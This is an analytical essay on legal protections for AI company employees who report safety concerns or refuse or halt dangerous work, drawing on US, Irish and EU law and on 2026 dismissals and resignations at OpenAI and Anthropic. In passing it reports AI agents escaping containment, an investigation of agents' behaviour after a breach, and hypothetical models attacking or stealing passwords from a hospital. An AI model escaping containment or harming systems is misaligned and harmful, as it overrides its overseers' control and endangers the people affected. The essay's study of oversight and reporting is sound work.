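Some laws protect an employee only if she reports to a particular outside body. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, said it dismissed him soon after he reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers. He had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not use the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Commission.

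After the ruling, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 federal law on corporate fraud, still protects employees of listed companies who report fraud to their supervisors. But an employee has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and Somers had not filed one. The law also doesn't offer Dodd-Frank's double back pay.

For AI staff, the case matters mainly when a safety problem is also a securities problem. Suppose a company has told investors that it tests every model before use, and an engineer knows that this is false. If she reports it only to the company's hotline, she cannot bring a claim under Dodd-Frank. If she also reports it to the Commission, the law could cover her. The decision therefore gives employees a reason to report outside the company early, when companies ask them to report internally first. SB 53 and the Grassley bill avoid this problem by also protecting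 reports to managers.

### Refusing dangerous work

Most American law on refusing work concerns danger to the worker who refuses. The leading case began in 1974 at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, where a wire screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling appliance parts. A maintenance worker fell through it and died. Twelve days later a foreman told two others to work on the screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put reprimands in their files.

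In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department rule that protects workers who refuse dangerous work. The rule covers a worker only if they refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to get the hazard corrected through normal enforcement. The worker must also, where possible, have asked the employer to fix it.

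An engineer who refuses to switch on an untested model meets some of these conditions. She refuses in good faith, she has asked for the test, and no inspector could arrive before midnight. But the model does not threaten to injure her, and the rule protects workers from conditions they would be exposed to themselves. A later California law on emergencies has a similar limit. It lets workers leave or stay away when they reasonably believe a workplace is unsafe, and JD Supra's *Employers Beware* explains that unsafe means a real danger to a person who enters or remains on the premises.

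Congress has sometimes protected workers who refuse work to protect the public. Truck drivers may refuse to drive if they reasonably fear that the vehicle's condition will seriously injure them or the public, and if they have asked the employer to correct the fault. Nuclear workers may refuse to take part in a practice that breaks the nuclear safety laws if they have told the employer what is illegal about it. Federal protections are set industry by industry, as the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* shows, and no statute gives AI engineers a comparable right to refuse.

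None of the federal AI proposals protects refusal. Gitau and colleagues want to protect employees who disobey an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or state AI law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) would do something close to this for people who work on federal contracts, through a clause on refusing to obey an order that would require breaking the law. Both chambers had passed versions by July 2026, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, and Newsroom America reported that the Senate's bill was listed for the House floor on 30 November. The value of this protection to AI staff would depend on whether their work falls under a government contract.

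New York's labour law already goes further than any of these. It protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Of the laws in the table, it is the best suited to someone who thinks that a legal launch is dangerous. But it may help few of the people who would want to use it, because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

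### Laws that let workers stop work

In the Whirlpool case, the Supreme Court distinguished refusing work from halting it. It reasoned that the rule was modest partly because workers could not use it to order the employer to fix a hazard or to remove other people from danger. The two men could refuse to go onto the screen, but the foreman could send someone else.

The offshore rules give workers more power because the regulator requires each operator to grant it. Norway gives a similar power to elected safety representatives in most workplaces. A representative who believes that employees' lives or health are in immediate danger, with no other way to avert it, may halt the work until the labour inspectorate decides whether it can continue. The representative is not liable for the employer's losses. This power, with its outside review, is close to the right to halt work that employees at AI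 companies lack, but it again covers only danger to employees.

A 1989 EU directive on workplace safety comes closer to covering danger to strangers. Employers must ensure that workers who face a serious and imminent danger to themselves or other people, and who cannot reach their immediate superior, can take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences. An employer may not disadvantage them for this unless they were careless or negligent. Legislators were thinking of fires and gas leaks, and it is unclear whether "other persons" includes people harmed by software far from the workplace. Still, an engineer who discovers that a model is attacking a hospital and cannot reach her manager would have a better legal argument for shutting it down in Dublin than in San Francisco.

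### The skipped test in San Francisco and Dublin

The engineer who finds no record of the test can email the state attorney general straight away if she works for a large developer in San Francisco. SB 53 protects her if safety risk is part of her job. If it isn't, California's general whistleblower law probably protects her, because it covers any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a breach of law. Neither law protects her if she calls a newspaper.

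She can also refuse to switch the model on, but California's general law protects refusals less than reports. An employee who reports a breach needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. The statute makes no such allowance for refusals, and in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) a state appeal court held that a refusal is protected only if the work would actually have broken the law. If her colleague did run the test on Tuesday and forgot to log it, her email to the attorney general is still protected, but the company could discipline her for refusing, unless its own policy protects people who refuse on suspicion.

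If she locks the model's account herself so that nobody can launch it, no California law protects her for doing so, even if the test later finds something serious. She might win protection for the email explaining why she did it. The company could then argue that it dismissed her for interfering with its systems, but it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her even without the email.

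In Dublin she does not need to decide whether the skipped test breaks any law. If she reasonably believes that the launch is likely to endanger someone's health or safety, she can report it to an authority, or to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports to the right body. It does not matter that her colleague had run the test, as long as her belief was reasonable. She could lawfully call a reporter that evening only if the danger looked imminent or manifest, or if another exception applied. Otherwise she might have to wait months for the authority to respond.

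Ireland's whistleblowing law protects what she tells her manager when she refuses, but not the refusal itself. For stronger protection she would have to rely on Irish workplace-safety law, which forbids employers to punish staff who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. She would have a fair case if the model were already copying passwords from a hospital. But at six in the evening she knows only that a test is missing, and a tribunal might well decide that a danger she can't yet identify isn't imminent.

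## Whether an employee who uses one power keeps the other

An engineer who emails the state attorney general about a skipped test on Tuesday may find a reason to halt a different launch on Thursday. The right to warn can support a right to halt work only if she still works there on Thursday, can still open the test log, and has colleagues who will answer her questions. A court might eventually order the company to take her back, but the launch would happen before the hearing. No AI company has granted a halt right that an employee could lose, so the evidence comes from people who lost, or gave up, their informal influence over the work.

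### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were safety researchers at OpenAI. In July 2025 they had co-authored a paper on overseeing AI models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering. They thought the method useful but imperfect and possibly fragile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Balesni was seeking a commitment from several AI companies to keep that reasoning readable. Korbak was a point of contact for the evaluation group METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

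According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the investigation. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI to state by the 24th whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. On 12 September Altman said that giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

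OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch and his two co-authors, advocates who help AI whistleblowers, think this showed that the promise was hollow. A less damning reading is that a company can agree to share information through a contract while forbidding its staff to share it in other ways.

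The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, reporting that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not identify the information or the recipient, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal later added the researchers' names, citing anonymous sources.

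The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

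Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details, and that "talking to METR" was his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to Koch, Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which OpenAI's IT staff had mistakenly left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

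OpenAI answered on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It still did not describe the conduct.

More details came out on 22 October. According to EconoTimes, the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt was among the people OpenAI had let into its offices that summer, so the dispute may have been more about where staff talked to him and what they told him than about whether they could talk to him at all.

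Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated and dismissed three people who worked on safety and had dealt with outside safety groups. On the published accounts, none of them had warned the public about a particular launch or tried to stop one. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke rules that were clear at the time, and about why OpenAI dismissed them instead of giving them a warning. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company may punish an outspoken employee for breaking a rule but overlook the same breach by a quiet one. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who discussed their work with outsiders on Signal, but OpenAI has not published any.

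Wang's account is the hardest to reconcile with the company's. If her only offence was opening an email by mistake and reporting it at once, dismissal was a very harsh response. But OpenAI has not said whether that was the incident it meant, so there may be more to her case than she has described.

The public record appears to have changed little between late October and early December. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details within weeks. Signing them would meet one of the researchers' requests, though Brockman had already committed the company to something similar before it dismissed the researchers.

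### What a dismissed employee can no longer do

A dismissed employee loses her login, her place in launch meetings and the colleagues who might have told her that something was wrong. She would also lose any right to halt work, because only someone inside the company can use it. Balesni had been working with OpenAI's top executives and board on the commitment about readable reasoning. A week after the dismissals, he and two other former employees publicly asked the company's committees to preserve what he had been working on.

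An employee who is dismissed immediately loses the right to halt work. She can still warn the public, but less effectively over time, because her knowledge of the company's models goes out of date within months and her confidentiality duties usually last longer than that. An employee who has both rights therefore has a reason to use the halt first.

If the engineer warns first, she risks losing the chance to halt later launches. Suppose she would find a good reason to halt a launch about once a year and would otherwise stay for four more years. If telling a newspaper carries a 25% chance of dismissal, she loses one future halt on average. If a confidential report to a regulator carries a 2% chance, she loses less than a tenth of one. The loss is smaller if her replacement is as watchful as she was, and larger if her dismissal frightens other people out of calling halts.

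The researchers believe that OpenAI's handling of their case has had that second effect, and Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported their warning of a "chilling" effect on employees. Nobody has measured this effect, and the three researchers are not neutral witnesses, since they have just lost their jobs. But the search of the phones gives their claim some weight. An employee who had contacted a regulator from her own phone might reasonably wonder what she would do if security staff asked her to unlock it. Deleting the messages beforehand might not help, because disappearing messages can look like evidence of guilt, though AIWI, which advises insiders on digital privacy, presumably sees them as ordinary caution.

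Employees who object inside the company can also be dismissed, so halting first is not necessarily safe. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's planned erotica feature, the closest case to a failed halt at the company that year. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 is similar. By his account, which Mowshowitz reprints, the personnel department called his worries about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and the company's interviewers later asked about his team's "loyalty". OpenAI officially fired him for leaking a document, which he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier.

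If Aschenbrenner is right, an old contact with outsiders became grounds for dismissal only after he had annoyed people inside the company. That would weaken a right to halt work, because a manager who resented a halt could search the employee's past messages for another reason to punish them.

### People who left in order to speak

Other employees gave up their position voluntarily. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). Leaving made his warning more credible, since nobody could accuse him of promoting the company's shares, but it also ended whatever say he had in how Anthropic trained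 its models.

He warned that the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He was less clear about what he wanted anyone to do. Fortune (2026) complained that he proposed no legislation, named no leader who should step down and gave no example of executives ignoring a warning sign. The last criticism is unfair, because such examples would probably have been confidential and Anthropic might have sued him for publishing them. But he could have suggested a remedy without disclosing anything.

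Coxon had a chance to be more specific on 5 October, when he was due to testify to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). By 9 October, CBS News had a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower", almost certainly Coxon, who had repeated his warning in testimony.

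Four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something close to what Coxon seemed to want. Amodei said that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)), and Altman supported him. The resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke, but he had already signed the July appeal for tools to slow AI development, and Anthropic had paused some of its training before Coxon left. Nobody has reported that the resignation stopped a training run or changed who at Anthropic can stop one.

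The warning had larger effects outside the company, but none of them halted work either. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said Anthropic's planned share offering must wait until somebody could investigate the whistleblower's claims (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). The offering went ahead on 19 November.

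David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a more definite request. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October, days after the news of the dismissals. He argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", that this no longer works now that its models are more capable, and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants. He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

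A right to halt work would fit well among such layers because it lets a second person catch the first one's mistake, though Constantin does not report that Robinson asked for one. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It had announced similar measures after the Hugging Face breach, so the reply is weak evidence that Robinson's departure changed anything. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before his essay came out. He may have argued for that decision while he worked there, which would mean he had more influence as an employee than as an essayist, but no published account establishes this.

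An OpenAI researcher resigned in February after two years because of "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users. She explained her reasons in the New York Times. Like Coxon and Robinson, she reached far more people by leaving than she could have by objecting in a meeting, but was no longer there when the company made its next decision.

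### People who spoke and stayed

Not everyone who spoke out had to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours and, as far as anyone has reported, kept his job. According to Gold and colleagues, he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at under 10%, and that Anthropic had good intentions but no plan for avoiding AI beyond human control. He soon added that the company's risk report rates the danger from present models as low. He may have added this under pressure from his employer, or because he wanted to be accurate.

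Hundreds of employees had signed the July appeal without known penalty, and their companies endorsed it. Neither the appeal nor Hubinger's warning contained confidential information or accused a particular manager of a particular mistake. Such warnings seem fairly safe for the people who give them, but they are of little use for stopping a specific piece of work. To stop one launch, the engineer would have to tell somebody which test is missing, and disclosing that could get her fired.

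An employee who warns the public anonymously may be able to keep the power to halt work. In his September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal quoted an unnamed employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". His first question asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. If OpenAI never found out who made the remark, that person may still be able to object to the next evaluation from inside. But the remark was probably a media leak under OpenAI's policy, so the employee's position depends on nobody tracing it.

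AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people at an earlier stage, where insiders can ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information or giving their names. The engineer could ask whether an older test of the same kind would normally cover the gap she has found. She would learn whether she had a good reason for a halt before using up any goodwill, but she probably wouldn't get an answer before midnight.

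### Two figures about retaliation

Many whistleblower advocates believe that internal reports are riskier for employees than public warnings, partly because people who first reported internally made up 75% of successful whistleblowers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 but 95% of its documented retaliation cases.

Both figures reach the AI debate through AIWI, which attributes them to the Commission. It gives a year for the 75% but not for the 95%, and no number of cases for either. In its later review of OpenAI's policy, AIWI used a related figure from research by Kohn and others, which found that more than nine in ten cases of corporate retaliation involved people who had reported internally. That research covered cases across the federal whistleblower laws, a wider category than cases at the Commission. The first author is presumably Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer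 who leads the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit. The centre advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. This advice may well be sound, but it comes from people who represent employees for whom internal reporting went wrong.

The estimate that internal reporting carries about six times the risk is an odds ratio. Among the retaliation cases, 19 people reported internally first for every one who went outside first (95 divided by 5). Among the successful whistleblowers, the ratio is 3 to 1 (75 divided by 25). Dividing 19 by 3 gives about 6.3.

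This reasoning works only if the 75% describes everyone who reports wrongdoing, but it describes people who won awards. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 100 suffer retaliation, 95 of them after reporting internally first. The table shows how the risk of retaliation on each route depends on how many of the 1,000 reported internally first.

| Share of all reporters who went inside first | Retaliation among those who went inside first | Retaliation among those who went outside first | Ratio |
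|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 1% | 19 |
| 75% | 12.7% | 2% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 10.6% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 98% | 9.7% | 25% | 0.4 |

At 95% the extra risk disappears, because internal reporters are then as common among all reporters as among those who suffered retaliation. Above that, going outside first looks more dangerous. The ratios depend on the choice of 95% as internal reporters' share of retaliation cases, but not on the choice of 100 cases. If the correct share is 90%, the ratio in the second row falls from 6.3 to 3.

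The true share of internal-first reporters is probably above 75%. That figure covers only award winners, all of whom went to the Commission, so it leaves out employees who reported a problem to a manager who fixed it. There may be a great many of them. AIWI expects the share among AI staff to be at least 75%, which would lower the ratio. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied went to an outsider first, which suggests a lower share, but these were 30 notable cases and not a sample of ordinary complaints.

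Retaliation can also lead someone to report outside the company. An employee who reports a problem to her manager and loses her job has a strong motive to contact the Commission, while a colleague whose manager thanked him has no such motive. The 95% would then partly reflect who contacts the Commission. On the other hand, the records miss people who reported internally, lost their jobs and signed a severance agreement without telling any authority. Counting them would make internal reporting look more dangerous than it does in the table.

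The 95% figure shows that going to the company first does not protect people from retaliation, since so many of the known victims had done so. The engineer cannot use either figure, or both together, to estimate how likely she is to suffer retaliation on either route. None of the people counted is known to have had the power to halt anything.

One plausible explanation for a higher risk inside the company is that a company can retaliate only against someone it can identify. A manager usually knows who complained to him, while a regulator may keep its informant's name secret. An employee who calls a halt is easier to identify than someone who reports to a manager or a regulator, because the reviewer has to question her that evening. She has also cost the company money and embarrassed somebody. If identification makes internal reports risky, halts would be even riskier unless the company protected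 the people who call them.

OpenAI's 2026 policy offers a little of this protection. The company checks on the people concerned 30 to 45 days after it closes a case, but AIWI notes that it does so only in cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment. An engineer who reported a skipped test would apparently get no check unless she came back to complain of mistreatment. Even if she got one, a manager who wanted to be rid of her could wait until the next annual review. A company that granted a right to halt work could find out whether people are punished for using it by recording, a year after each halt, whether the person who called it still works there and has access to the same systems. It could then compare the results with those for colleagues in similar jobs who never called a halt.
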